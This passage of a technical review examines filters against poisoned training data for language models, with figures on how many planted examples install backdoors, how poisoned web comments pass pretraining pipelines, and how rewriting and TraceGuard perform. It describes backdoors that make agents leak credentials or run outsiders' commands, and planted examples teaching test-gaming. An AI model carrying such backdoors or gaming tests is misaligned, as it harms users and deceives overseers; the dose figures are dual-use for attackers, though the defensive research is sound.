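The 0.865 is good evidence of a link between the code and the harmful answers, since the secure and insecure examples look so alike. But the scores would still make a mediocre filter. If both sets of scores followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that removed 1% of the secure code would remove about 22% of the insecure code.

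The bigger problem is that the scores were close to chance before the models had trained on the insecure code, so a developer would have needed to create the misaligned model first. The signal also depended on the model. When the fine-tuned Mistral model scored the code against harmful answers from Qwen, the AUC fell only to 0.832. When the fine-tuned Qwen model scored it against harmful answers from Mistral, the AUC was 0.247, so the secure code usually got the higher score.

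### Removing a fifth of Tulu 3

The same method did better at an easier task. Reddy and colleagues compared the gradient of every Tulu 3 example with those of 43,469 unsafe prompt-and-answer pairs and removed the 20% of examples that were most similar. They trained four models on the rest and tested them with a jailbreak that adds a computer-generated string to a harmful request to make the model comply. The table shows the jailbreak's success rate in per cent.

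| Model | No filter | Random removal | Judge | Gradient filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7 | 52.0 | 47.3 | 37.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 30.3 |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3 | 48.0 | 46.3 | 41.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7 | 9.7 | 8.7 | 7.0 |

The gradient filter gave the lowest rate in all four cases, even though a small Qwen model had computed the gradients. Tulu 3 contained no planted examples, so the result concerns unintended harm from ordinary data.

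The comparison with the judge is less fair than it looks. The judge, Qwen 3 8B, scored each example from 0 to 5 for unsafe content, and the program broke ties at random. This method removed between 15.4% and 15.7% of each of seven quite different subsets, including mathematics, code and tables. Such similar rates suggest that most of these examples had the same harmless score and that the program chose among them at random. If so, the judge singled out only about 5% of Tulu 3, and the other 15% of the dataset that was removed was chosen almost at random.

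A test with smaller cuts supports this interpretation. When the researchers removed only 5% of the data for Llama 3.2 1B, the jailbreak succeeded 36.3% of the time with the judge and 35.0% with the gradient filter, a difference well within the margin of error. The gradient filter's advantage appeared when there was no objectionable text left for the judge to flag. At a 40% cut, neither filter did better than no filtering.

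### Influence first, then content

Thota and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, combine influence tracing with content checks. They study summarisation models whose training data contains planted document-summary pairs, in which the summary reverses the document's sentiment, adds abuse, changes a fact or introduces a social bias.

The filter first fine-tunes a model on the suspected data. It then estimates each pair's influence on the model's loss on 1,000 clean documents and keeps the 20% with the largest influence as candidates. It removes candidates that fail any of four checks for sentiment, unsafe language, factual agreement with the document and unequal treatment of social groups.

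The reasoning is that a planted pair has to change the model a lot to be worth planting. When 10% of the data was planted, the most influential fifth of pairs contained between 71% and 86% of the planted ones, depending on the model and the type of harm. At least half of that fifth was clean, so the content checks were needed to raise precision to between 86% and 96%. Those checks would miss a planted preference for a brand, however influential the examples were.

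Thota and Nilizadeh also tested an attacker who knows about the filter and spreads the planted pairs evenly across high, medium and low influence. Recall (the true positive rate) fell from 90.4% to 73.8%, and precision from 89.2% to 84.6%.

The real drop may be much larger, because the recall figures may count only the planted pairs that the first stage selected as candidates. For BART, one of the models, the first stage selected 86% of the pairs with reversed sentiment, but the reported recall was 93%. A two-stage filter cannot catch more planted pairs than its first stage selects. If only the high-influence third of the attacker's pairs reached the content checks, and the checks caught 73.8% of those, the filter found about a quarter of everything planted.

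### Cost, knowledge and blind spots

A gradient filter that runs on a small model can use less computing than a judge, though gradient filters have a reputation for using a lot. A language model uses roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter to read a token and six to train on it. An 8-billion-parameter judge that read all the training data of a 32-billion-parameter model would use about a twelfth as much computing as training that model. The 0.6-billion-parameter model that scored Tulu 3 would use less than a hundredth as much as the training.

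As with activation clustering, the saving disappears if the filter needs a model that has already trained on the suspected data. Thota and Nilizadeh's method needs one, and so did the test on insecure code. This is tolerable for a small fine-tuning job. Thota and Nilizadeh report that computing influence took 14 minutes for their smaller models and about three hours for the larger ones. Both methods also need access to the weights of the model that computes the gradients, while a judge can be any model the developer can send text to.

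An ordinary judge model can start screening data without knowing what behaviour shift the planted examples are meant to cause. A gradient filter like the one used on Tulu 3 needs examples of the behaviour to compare with, so the developer has to guess what that shift is. Unsafe answers are easy to collect because everyone agrees they are unwanted. To find a hidden preference, the developer would have to write answers that favour the same company or country as the planted data. To find a backdoor, the examples would probably need to include the trigger.

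A judge model can name the theme it found, so a person can check for mistakes by reading the examples. This is harder with a gradient score, which comes without an explanation. The gradient filter on Tulu 3 removed 39% of a subset built around harmful requests, including an example in which the assistant refuses. A refusal's gradient may resemble that of an unsafe answer because both respond to the same kind of request, but the score alone is not enough to confirm this.

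Different methods of tracing influence can also point to different examples. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that a single type of method may give an incomplete picture, and that someone acting in bad faith could choose the type whose results suit them. A developer who suspects a contractor of planting data should therefore not treat one high influence score as proof.

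## How much of the shift remains when some planted examples get through

Most of the filters described so far leave some planted examples in the data. The shift rarely grows in proportion to the planted data, so a filter that removes 80% of the planted examples rarely removes 80% of the shift. Some backdoors appear at nearly full strength once the model has trained on enough planted examples, so removing 80% may stop the backdoor or have no effect. Other shifts depend on what share of the data is planted, and some backdoors become stronger when the developer adds clean data.

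### Backdoors that need a minimum number of examples

Souly and colleagues ran the largest pretraining test of this question. They trained 72 models, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. In the data they planted 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to make the model write gibberish after a trigger. They measured how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output, and counted the attack as successful if the rise was more than 50.

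The backdoor failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens.

If a backdoor needs k planted documents and someone plants n of them, a filter with true positive rate T has to leave fewer than k:

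n(1 − T) < k, so T > 1 − k/n

Souly and colleagues found that 250 planted documents were enough for the backdoor and 100 were not, but they tested nothing in between. If 1,000 documents are planted, a filter has to catch more than 75% of them to leave fewer than 250, and 90% to leave 100. A filter that catches 80% leaves 200, and the experiment doesn't show whether that is enough for the backdoor. The required rates rise with the number of planted documents. For 10,000, they are 97.5% and 99%.

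Souly and colleagues found the same dependence on the number of planted examples in two other settings. In one, they resumed the pretraining of a partly trained model to plant the switch from English to German. In the other, they fine-tuned a chat model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. A developer therefore can't rely on a large clean dataset to prevent this kind of backdoor.

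Further training on clean data slowly weakened the German backdoor. The researchers did not test whether backdoors from pretraining survive the later training that turns a model into a chatbot.

### Why 250 is not a universal threshold

The number of planted examples needed varies a lot between backdoors. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) reports a threshold of about 50 examples for a fine-tuning backdoor that makes a model answer "Sure" when the prompt contains the trigger. The threshold was similar for datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples and for models with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters. If 1,000 examples were planted, a filter would have to catch more than 95% of them to bring the number below that threshold.

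In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) found a much higher threshold. Their backdoor makes a software agent send out the user's credentials once the system date reaches a chosen year. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model 161 times, varying the numbers of planted and clean examples separately, and counted the backdoor as installed if it worked at least 90% of the time. No run with fewer than 750 planted examples met that standard, even when they made up almost half of the data. With about 1,000 or more, success was common.

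Near the threshold, the result depended largely on chance. Four runs that differed only in their random seed had attack success rates ranging from 23% to 99.7%. Removing a little over a quarter of 1,000 planted examples would probably have been enough, but removing two-thirds of 3,000 might have had no effect.

The backdoor also stayed better hidden when the training data had at least as many clean examples as planted ones. In that case, 31 of the 36 models with the backdoor misbehaved on at most 2% of prompts without the trigger, compared with 7 of 27 when most examples were planted. A filter that removed only some of the planted examples from a mostly planted dataset could therefore leave the backdoor working and make it harder to notice. Pallakonda and colleagues did not test this, and few developers would train on such a dataset.

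A backdoor can also need far more than 1,000 examples. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to plant one that would make an agent run an outsider's command. When 0.1% of the pretraining data was planted, a 4-billion-parameter model ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 20.0% of test prompts. With a tenth as much planted data, the rate was 0.8%, so removing 90% of the planted documents would have removed about 96% of the shift. With 2,500 planted documents, the smallest number tested, the rate was 1.4%.

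These figures come from one training run per dose. Three runs at the highest dose averaged only 10.5%, so the difference between the two lower doses is probably noise. Hu and colleagues still conclude that a filter would need to catch nearly every planted example, because success rates rose with model size and simpler backdoors need few examples. A 1.4% rate could also matter in an agent that many people use every day.

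### A preference that followed the percentage

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov and colleagues found a different pattern for an always-on preference. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 on a mix of clean answers and planted answers written by a model that had been made to favour Catholicism. When 40% of the examples were planted, Gemma's preference shifted as much with 2,000 planted examples out of 5,000 as with 4,000 out of 10,000.

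If the share is what matters, the effect of a filter depends on what else is in the data. With T for the true positive rate, F for the false positive rate and p for the planted share before filtering, the share afterwards is

p′ = p(1 − T) / (p(1 − T) + (1 − p)(1 − F))

Suppose a filter removes 80% of the planted examples and no clean ones. If 2,000 of 5,000 examples were planted, 400 of the remaining 3,400 are planted, so the share falls from 40% to about 12%, a reduction of 71%. If only 1% of the data was planted, the share falls by almost 80%. But if all of it was planted, as in the main experiments of *Phantom Transfer*, the share is still 100% after filtering, and the model trains on a smaller planted dataset.

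A developer can also lower the share of planted examples without identifying any of them, by adding clean data. Schrodi and colleagues (2025) studied preferences that a model passes on through unrelated text. The transfer nearly stopped when a quarter of the data came from a model without the preference.

The true positive rate also counts all planted examples equally, though some shift the model's behaviour more than others. Draganov and colleagues sorted the prompts by how many different good answers they allow. After training on 5,000 planted answers to the most open-ended prompts, the model named Catholicism more than 50% of the time. With moderately open-ended prompts, the figure was below 20%. A filter that mostly caught answers to arithmetic questions would therefore reduce the shift less than its true positive rate suggests.

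The percentage result comes from one target and one model, so it is weaker evidence than the count result of Souly and colleagues. Both could be right if the remaining shift depends on whether the clean data counteract the planted data. Ordinary text almost never contains a backdoor's trigger, so training on more of it does little to weaken the link between the trigger and the behaviour. In *Phantom Transfer*, the clean examples were short answers to the same kind of prompt as the planted ones, and each probably moved the model back towards its usual preferences. Neither group tested this explanation.

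### When clean data strengthen a backdoor

Clean data can also make planted examples more effective. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes planted examples that do almost nothing alone but create a backdoor when mixed with clean examples.

In the main experiment, the researchers told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The answers contained only numbers, so the training data contained no German. For the clean examples, the same model continued lists for users with other names or no name, without the German instruction. The researchers then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on the lists and asked it ordinary questions, such as what its favourite colour was.

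After training on 5,000 planted lists alone, the model never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean lists, it answered in German 72% of the time if the question mentioned Michael, and never if the question mentioned another name or no name. Training on the 5,000 planted lists alone for the same number of steps still produced no German, so the longer training was not the cause. Training on 100,000 planted lists without clean ones produced German in at most 4% of answers.

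Clarke and colleagues also kept the dataset at 30,000 examples and varied the planted share. The German rate was 0% with no planted examples, peaked at 58.7% when 30% were planted, and was 0% again when all were planted. The exact peak is uncertain, because in a second set of runs the rate at 30% was 36.7% and the highest rate came at 35%.

The effect seen with hidden signals in number lists also occurred with the old bird names that push a model towards a nineteenth-century worldview. After training on 600 planted names and no clean ones, Qwen3-8B showed that worldview in 8.1% of its answers to Michael. Adding 20,000 names still in use today as clean examples raised the figure to 71.9%. In a third experiment, the planted examples showed a model gaming its tests after being told to do whatever passed the grading. When given that instruction, the trained model gave misaligned answers 6.7%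 of the time if it had trained on planted examples alone, and 15.7% of the time if they made up a fifth of the data.

Behaviour usually shifted only when the clean data resembled the planted data. When general instructions from Alpaca replaced all the clean number lists, the German rate was 0%. In the test-gaming experiment, however, the share of misaligned answers still rose somewhat with Alpaca, to 9.7%.

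### The regression explanation

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with ridge regression, a statistical method that gives each feature a weight and penalises large weights. Their regression has two features, the task (continuing a number list) and the trigger (the name Michael). Every planted example contains both, so either could account for the German. The task takes up most of the prompt while the trigger is a single name, so the regression can fit the data with a small weight on the task, which the penalty favours. An ordinary question that mentions Michael does not involve number lists, so the language model answers it in English.

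Clean examples contain the task without the German tendency. To fit both kinds of example, the regression has to put the weight on the name instead. The share of the original tendency that then appears on ordinary prompts with the trigger is

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q n_c))

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of planted and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean task resembles the planted one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c express the penalty as counts of imaginary examples that don't show the tendency. The number with only the task is a, and the number with only the trigger is c, which is much larger.

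With the researchers' illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, and with q = 1, 5,000 planted examples alone give L = 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 0.03. Adding 100,000 clean examples shrinks the last term from 30 to 0.015 and raises L to 0.76. This is close to the measured 72%, but the researchers chose the constants for illustration, so the match is not evidence for the model. The model is better supported by the fact that it produces a peak when the dataset's size is fixed. L falls when there are too few planted examples, because c/n_p becomes large, and also when there are too few clean ones, because the last term becomes large.

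The experiments showed a threshold that the formula lacks. With 400 planted and 100,000 clean examples, the formula gives about 0.21, but the trained model never answered in German.

### Could partial filtering strengthen a backdoor?

Clarke and colleagues did not test a filter, so any answer has to be inferred from their other results. The simplest case is a filter that removes planted examples and keeps all the clean ones. In the formula, L always falls when n_p falls and n_c stays the same. The researchers also trained models on 100,000 clean examples and different numbers of planted ones. Those results show roughly what such a filter would achieve if the data started with 5,000 planted examples and the filter missed a random selection of them.

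| Planted examples left | Share of the 5,000 removed | Answers in German |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0% | 72.0% |
| 1,500 | 70% | 70.0% |
| 650 | 87% | 32.7% |
| 500 | 90% | 18.0% |
| 400 | 92% | 0% |

Removing the first 70% of the planted examples hardly changes the backdoor, but removing another 22% eliminates it. The table shows no evidence that partial filtering makes the backdoor stronger.

The risk arises if the developer replaces the examples that the filter removes. Suppose a contractor delivers 30,000 number lists, all planted. A filter removes 70% of them, and the developer replaces those with clean lists of the same kind. The new dataset matches the one at the peak of the fixed-size experiment, so the German rate could rise from 0% to almost 59%. Without the replacements, the remaining 9,000 planted lists would probably have had no effect.

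This chain of events is plausible for a small fine-tuning dataset from a single source. It is unlikely in pretraining, because planted documents make up such a small share of the data that removing some of them moves the dataset further from the peak. Clarke and colleagues tested only small language models and an image classifier, and did no pretraining.

Developers can't clear a suspicious batch of data just by fine-tuning a model on it alone and finding no change in behaviour, because the backdoor may appear only after the batch is mixed with other data. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising features that identify a source, such as templates or tags, before combining data from several sources. They have not tested this as a defence, but when they removed the names from all the number lists, the German rate fell to 0% in all nine settings they tried.

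### Brand preferences at three doses

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, were the first to test whether shifts planted in pretraining survive the later training of a chatbot. They pretrained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them planted, and then trained the models to be helpful and safe. Three of the four intended shifts survived:

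- writing gibberish after a trigger
- repeating the user's prompt after a trigger
- preferring one product or false fact to another, with no trigger

The fourth was a backdoor meant to make the models comply with harmful requests, but the models never learned it properly.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the gibberish backdoor with less planted text. It worked about as well at 0.01% of the tokens as at 0.1%, so a filter that caught 90% of the planted text would have made almost no difference. The backdoor still had a clear effect at 0.001%.

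Graf and colleagues measured how three doses of planted text shifted models' brand preferences. They used three pairs of rivals (Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, Pfizer and Moderna) and planted short questions and answers that favoured the first of each pair. They then gave each model pairs of new answers, identical except that the two names were swapped, and counted how often it assigned a higher probability to the answer favouring the first brand. Models trained on clean data did so 51% to 57% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points the planted text added, before and after the researchers fine-tuned the models on clean chat and safety data.

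| Model size (parameters) | Before, 0.001% planted | Before, 0.01% | Before, 0.1% | After, 0.001% planted | After, 0.01% | After, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 9.5 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 5.5 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 16.0 | 20.1 | 3.1 | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 15.1 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 17.6 | 20.7 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 18.7 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 2.6 |

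Before fine-tuning, the shift levels off at around 20 points as the dose rises, so filtering appears to have little effect at high doses. In the largest model, removing 90% of the planted text, which would lower the dose from 0.1% to 0.01%, would leave 98% of the shift. Removing 99% would leave 59%. In the smallest model, the same cuts would leave 51% and 16%.

The table also shows similar shifts in two models that trained on similar amounts of planted text, although the planted share differed by a factor of ten. This complicates the idea that backdoors depend on the number of planted examples while preferences depend on their share. Graf and colleagues trained each model on about 40 tokens per parameter, so at the same share a larger model trained on more planted text. At a share of 0.01%, the 65-million-parameter model trained on about 260,000 planted tokens and shifted by 9.5 points. At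 0.001%, the 709-million-parameter model trained on about 284,000 and shifted by 11.1 points. The smaller model shifted by 3.0 points at that share.

The amount of planted text therefore predicts the shift better than its share of the training data does. The comparison is not conclusive because model size also changes, but it fits the explanation that clean data matter when they counteract the planted data. Web text rarely compares these brands, so adding more of it would do little to correct a preference between them.

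Fine-tuning on clean data reduced the shift more than most filters could have. In the largest model, it cut the effect of the highest dose from 19.0 points to 2.6, compared with 11.2 for a filter that caught 99% of the planted text. Some of that drop may come from the test, because the researchers changed the question format after fine-tuning. The remaining shifts in the two largest models are small and show no clear relation to dose.

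Later training does not reliably remove the shift. In models of up to 7 billion parameters, Zhang and colleagues still found a consistent preference for the planted products after two rounds of clean training. Their fine-tuning data and planted comparisons were both different, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

### Filtered models and the random-removal control

In *Insider Training*, Draganov and colleagues also trained models on the filtered data and compared them with models trained on data from which examples had been removed at random. None of their filters noticeably reduced the preference for turkeys or for the United Kingdom after supervised fine-tuning.

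This was almost inevitable, because those datasets contained only planted examples, so filtering could not lower the planted share. Without any filter, fine-tuning needed about 75% planted data to shift the preference, but reinforcement learning needed only 25%. If the share matters most, doubling the dataset with clean examples might have done more than any of these filters, since it would have cut the share to 50%.

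The reinforcement-learning datasets did contain clean prompts, so a filter could change what share of the data was planted. The table shows that share after each filter, calculated from the filter's true and false positive rates.

| Filter | Turkeys | UK, handwritten prompts | UK, Alpaca prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Random removal | 26% | 26% | 51% |
| Language-model judge | 21% | 24% | 48% |
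| Word frequency | 19% | 23% | 49% |
| Semantic | 10% | 24% | 47% |

For the United Kingdom, no filter lowered the share by more than three percentage points, but the preference still fell with both the Alpaca prompts and the handwritten ones described earlier. With the Alpaca prompts, it fell to 20% after random removal, roughly the level of the unpoisoned model. Random variation in training is again the most likely cause. The preference was slightly higher after the word-frequency filter (24%) and the semantic filter (27%).

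Filtering with the judge gave the lowest figure on those prompts, 14%, but the resulting model scored 19% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 51% for the model trained after random removal. A model that had lost so much general ability might choose the United Kingdom less often for reasons unrelated to the filter.

The filters consistently beat random removal only in the turkey runs, which are also the runs where filtering lowered the planted share most.

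## Several filters used together

If one filter leaves enough planted examples to shift the model's behaviour, the developer can add more filters. They can run every filter on all the data and remove anything that any of them flags. Alternatively, they can run a cheap filter first, run a more expensive one on only the examples it flags, and remove what the second filter also flags. The first approach catches more planted examples, but the second costs less and removes less clean data.

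### What three filters catch between them

Suppose filter A catches 50% of the planted examples, filter B catches 40% and filter C catches 30%, and each wrongly flags 2% of the clean ones. Suppose also that the filters are independent, so B is as likely to catch an example that A missed as one that A caught. If the developer removes every example that at least one filter flags, a planted example stays in the data only if all three miss it. The probability of that is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.21, so the filters together catch 79% of the planted examples. A clean example stays with a probability of 0.98³ ≈ 0.941, so the developer loses 5.9% of the clean data.

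A developer who wants to lose fewer clean examples could remove only those that both A and B flag. This catches 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% of the planted examples and removes 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04% of the clean ones. The table shows the results of these rules, and one in between, for 10,000 fine-tuning examples of which 500 are planted.

| Examples removed | Planted | Clean | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by A | 250 | 190 | 57% |
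| Flagged by A, B or C | 395 | 559 | 41% |
| Flagged by at least two of the three | 175 | 11 | 94% |
| Flagged by both A and B | 100 | 4 | 96% |

Real filters are rarely independent. If B and C catch only planted examples that A also catches, the three together catch 50%, the same as A alone. They can still remove up to 6% of the clean data, because their mistakes on clean examples may not overlap. A keyword list and a word-frequency filter are likely to miss the same planted text, since both depend on telltale words. A filter that checks which website a document came from has a better chance of catching what they miss.

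The developer can measure how much the filters overlap by planting harmless test examples and counting what the filters catch separately and together. If A and B were independent, together they would catch 70% of the test examples. A result close to 50% would mean that B catches almost nothing that A misses.

Whether a backdoor works can depend on how much the filters overlap. If someone plants 1,000 documents, three independent filters leave about 210 and three fully overlapping ones leave 500. Based on the results of Souly and colleagues, 500 would probably be enough for a simple backdoor, while 210 might or might not be. Backdoors failed with 100 documents in their experiments, and the developer would need something like four independent filters that each catch half of the planted documents to get below that number. With a 2% false positive rate each, those four would remove 7.8% of the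 clean data.

### A keyword list followed by a classifier

If filter B checks only the examples that filter A flags, the pair catches the same 20% of planted examples as when both must agree, but B processes less data. A is a poor choice for the first stage because it misses half of the planted examples, which then never reach B. The first filter should therefore have a low threshold for flagging examples.

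Suppose a broad keyword list flags 95% of the planted examples and 10% of the clean ones. A classifier then checks the flagged examples and marks 80% of the planted ones and 5% of the clean ones for removal. Together, the two filters remove 76% of all planted examples and 0.5% of all clean ones. If planted examples are rare, the classifier runs on only about a tenth of the data.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, designed a filter like this to keep knowledge related to biological weapons out of language models. It has two stages:

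1. A program searches every document for terms on a blocklist, which a language model compiled from 24,453 documents on the unwanted subject. Documents with fewer than two of the terms go straight into the training data.
2. A classifier reads the remaining documents and removes those that score above a threshold. The researchers made it by fine-tuning ModernBERT-Large, a small language model, on 198,184 documents, some of them labelled by experts.

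In the pretraining data, 91.6% of the documents passed at the first stage, so the classifier used 0.83% as much computing as training the model. The whole filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 GPUs, which would cost about $5,800 at $2 per GPU-hour.

The classifier's effect is clearest in the 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. The blocklist flagged 9.36% of those documents, and the classifier cleared nearly half of the flagged ones, so 4.96% were removed. The main filtered models used the blocklist alone for pretraining, which removed every document it flagged, or 8.42% of the total. O'Brien and colleagues preferred removing too much to missing something, and they observed no damage to unrelated abilities.

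This filter removes a topic, which is easier than removing planted data. The researchers knew the topic in advance, had thousands of examples of it, and wanted to remove every document about it, regardless of who wrote it or why. A developer looking for an unknown planted preference has no examples to start from. Missed documents probably also matter less when filtering a topic. A model that reads 5% of the usual material on a technical subject is likely to know much less about it, whereas missing 5% of 5,000 planted documents leaves 250, enough for a simple backdoor. The design would be more useful after a developer had found part of a planted campaign and could use it to write the list and train the classifier.

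### How many planted comments reach the corpus

An ordinary pipeline for cleaning web data already combines several filters, and a document has to pass them all. In an analysis called HalfLife, Graf and colleagues estimated how often a planted comment on a web page would get through:

P(included) = P(page accepts comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page passes the filters)

They took archived pages from Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages, and replaced existing comments with short planted questions and answers, without posting anything on real websites. They then ran the pages through the tools used for Dolma 3, the collection of pretraining data behind Olmo 3. The table shows what happens to a million pages in this process.

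| Step | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| The planted comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| The page passes rules on web address, length, symbols and repetition | 28.8% | 7,040 |
| The page passes the English-language filters | 40.4% | 2,840 |
| The page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% | 1,340 |

About 0.13% of the pages therefore end up in the corpus with a planted comment, though the paper's introduction gives 0.15%. Deduplicating whole documents made no difference.

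The three filtering steps together remove 94.5% of the pages with planted comments and 92.8% of the same pages with their original comments left in place. With true and false positive rates this close, the filters hardly distinguish planted comments from natural ones. They are applied to whole pages, and most of a page is text that the planter did not write.

That also explains why planted comments did not survive significantly more often after Graf and colleagues had a language model revise them over several rounds, using feedback on which ones had passed. Because the filters do not specifically detect planted text, a planter can learn little from their results, which gives the defender a small advantage.

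The 3.4% is weak protection, since anyone planting comments can skip pages without comments. About 3.9% of posted comments would reach the corpus, so getting 250 planted documents into it would take roughly 6,300 comments, a modest number for an automated campaign.

On the other hand, the researchers counted every page with comments as open to planting. In a separate count, only 23% of these pages had a form that accepted comments without an account. If nothing could be planted on the rest, the overall share would fall from 0.13% to about 0.03%. Moderation and spam filters, which the simulation left out, would lower it further.

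Graf and colleagues compare their 0.13% with Wikipedia, which makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. The comparison makes the opportunity to plant text look very large, but it assumes that someone has planted a comment on every page that accepts them. The estimate also comes from a single open pipeline, and commercial labs' filters may be stricter or looser.

Advertisers can also place text on other people's websites, but the researchers found no text advertisements in over a million advertising slots from Common Crawl. Nearly 93% of the slots were empty placeholders, because a browser normally fills them by running a script, which Common Crawl's crawler does not do. When the researchers loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser, most of the advertisements sat in separate frames whose text the crawler could not read. About 6% of the slots contained readable text, but none of it came from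 an advertiser. The way the crawler works therefore blocked this route, although nobody designed it as a defence.

### Rewriting the corpus

Some developers have a language model rephrase web pages in cleaner prose before training. This can also defend against planted examples, because it changes planted text without having to find it. Graf and colleagues tested rephrasing on pages that had already passed all the filters. They split each page into paragraphs of at most 225 words and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each one in the style of Wikipedia.

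They used the four kinds of planted text from the earlier pretraining experiments by Zhang, Rando and colleagues. The table shows how often the planted element remained after rewriting.

| Planted text | What had to survive | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | The trigger and the gibberish | 1.2% |
| A question repeated after a trigger | The word-for-word repetition | 1.0% |
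| A harmful answer after a trigger | The trigger | 6.7% |
| A claim that one brand or product is better than another | The claim | 65.3% |

Rewriting works well against backdoors triggered by odd strings, since a model asked for good English drops or corrects the strings. The other triggers the researchers tried survived no more often. However, the harmful answers survived in 70% of cases. Without the trigger, these answers can no longer teach a backdoor, but the developer still has to remove them by other means.

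About two-thirds of the favourable claims survived because a faithful paraphrase is supposed to preserve what a text claims. Losing the other third would probably make little difference at doses where the shift had already levelled off, as in the brand-preference experiments. Rewriting therefore complements a filter that judges content. It removes strange wording that the filter might overlook, but the filter is still needed to catch the claims.

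Rewriting the data also takes a lot of computing. If a model with 8 billion parameters rewrote all the training data for one with 32 billion, reading and writing every token would take about a sixth as much computing as the training. A developer who already rewrites pages to improve their quality gets the protection with no extra computing.

### Checking where the text came from

The defences that Graf and colleagues propose rely on the origin of a text more than on its wording. They suggest three changes to the pipeline:

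- The program that extracts text from web pages could separate comments from the main content, and either drop them or filter them more strictly.
- A filter could flag pages that let anyone post without an account, or give them less weight in training.
- The developer could compare copies of the same page from different crawls and treat newly added comments as a higher risk.

Dropping comments is the most thorough of these, since it would reduce the share that survives text extraction from 71.9% to nearly zero. It would also remove every useful comment, and on a discussion site the comments may be most of the page. Comparing crawls is more selective, but a genuine new comment looks the same as a planted one, so the comparison can only flag comments for another filter to check.

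Website owners could help by requiring accounts, limiting how fast people can post, and using moderation tools that flag repetitive comments. WordPress runs 85% of the pages where the researchers found comments, so a change to its default settings could protect much of the web.

Graf and colleagues did not test any of these measures. The argument for using them is that they should make mostly different mistakes from text filters. For example, a fluent comment in ordinary words can pass every check on wording and still be recognisable as one that a stranger added last week. These measures would not stop someone who owns the website or works at the lab.

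### Combining several signs of planting

Instead of letting each filter make its own decision, a program can combine their scores first. *TraceGuard* does this for images paired with text. It assumes that planted examples have to push the model in a common direction to be effective, so they should share patterns even if each one looks normal by itself. It uses existing image and text models to compute six features for every example:

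- Two features measure whether examples with similar images also have similar captions, and the reverse. A photograph of a dog with a caption about a cat scores badly, because the captions of similar photographs mention dogs.
- One feature measures whether moving from similar images to similar texts leads to the same examples as moving from similar texts to similar images.
- One measures how much more alike an example and its neighbours are in one medium than in the other.
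- One measures how common the example's most widely repeated phrase is in the whole dataset.
- One measures how much better the text fits those of similar images after the program deletes a phrase.

No single feature works on every attack. The table shows the share of planted examples that three measures caught in five published attacks, with the threshold set to flag 5% of the clean data. The similarity score is not one of the six features. It measures how well an image matches its caption, and developers often use it to clean image-caption data.

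| Attack | Similarity of image and caption | Image and text neighbours disagree | Repeated phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadCLIP | 2% | 16% | 28% |
| Shadowcast | 2% | 90% | 2% |
| MP-Nav | 10% | 75% | 0% |
| Text-Guided Backdoor | 12% | 9% | 100% |
| Concept-Guided Backdoor | 13% | 29% | 58% |

Averaging the features would hide these differences. Suppose a planted example ranks higher than 99% of the data on one feature and higher than 50% on the other five. Its average rank is about 58, which is lower than that of a clean example that ranks higher than 70% of the data on all six. In tests on five attacks, removing the examples with the highest average rank left attack success rates between 24% and 100%. TraceGuard removed the same number of examples and left success rates of at most 3.2%.

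The program avoids averaging by combining the features into five separate rankings. For each example, it counts how many rankings place that example in the top tenth, then chooses the ranking whose top examples have the highest counts. It cuts this ranking where the counts drop, and the examples above the cut are the first suspects. If many suspects share a phrase that is uncommon elsewhere, the program selects every example with that phrase instead. If there is no such phrase, it looks for a sharp drop in the feature values and keeps only the examples above it. On the MP-Nav data, these later steps raised the true positive rate from 5% to 100% and lowered the false positive rate from 20.1% to 4.4%.

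Across 19 attack settings, TraceGuard caught 98.4% of the planted examples on average and removed 5.4% of the clean ones. After training on the filtered data, measured attack success was at most 1% in 13 settings and at most 10% in 17. In one setting, the attack succeeded 89% of the time without a filter. TraceGuard reduced this to 4%, while removing the same number of examples at random left it at 89%.

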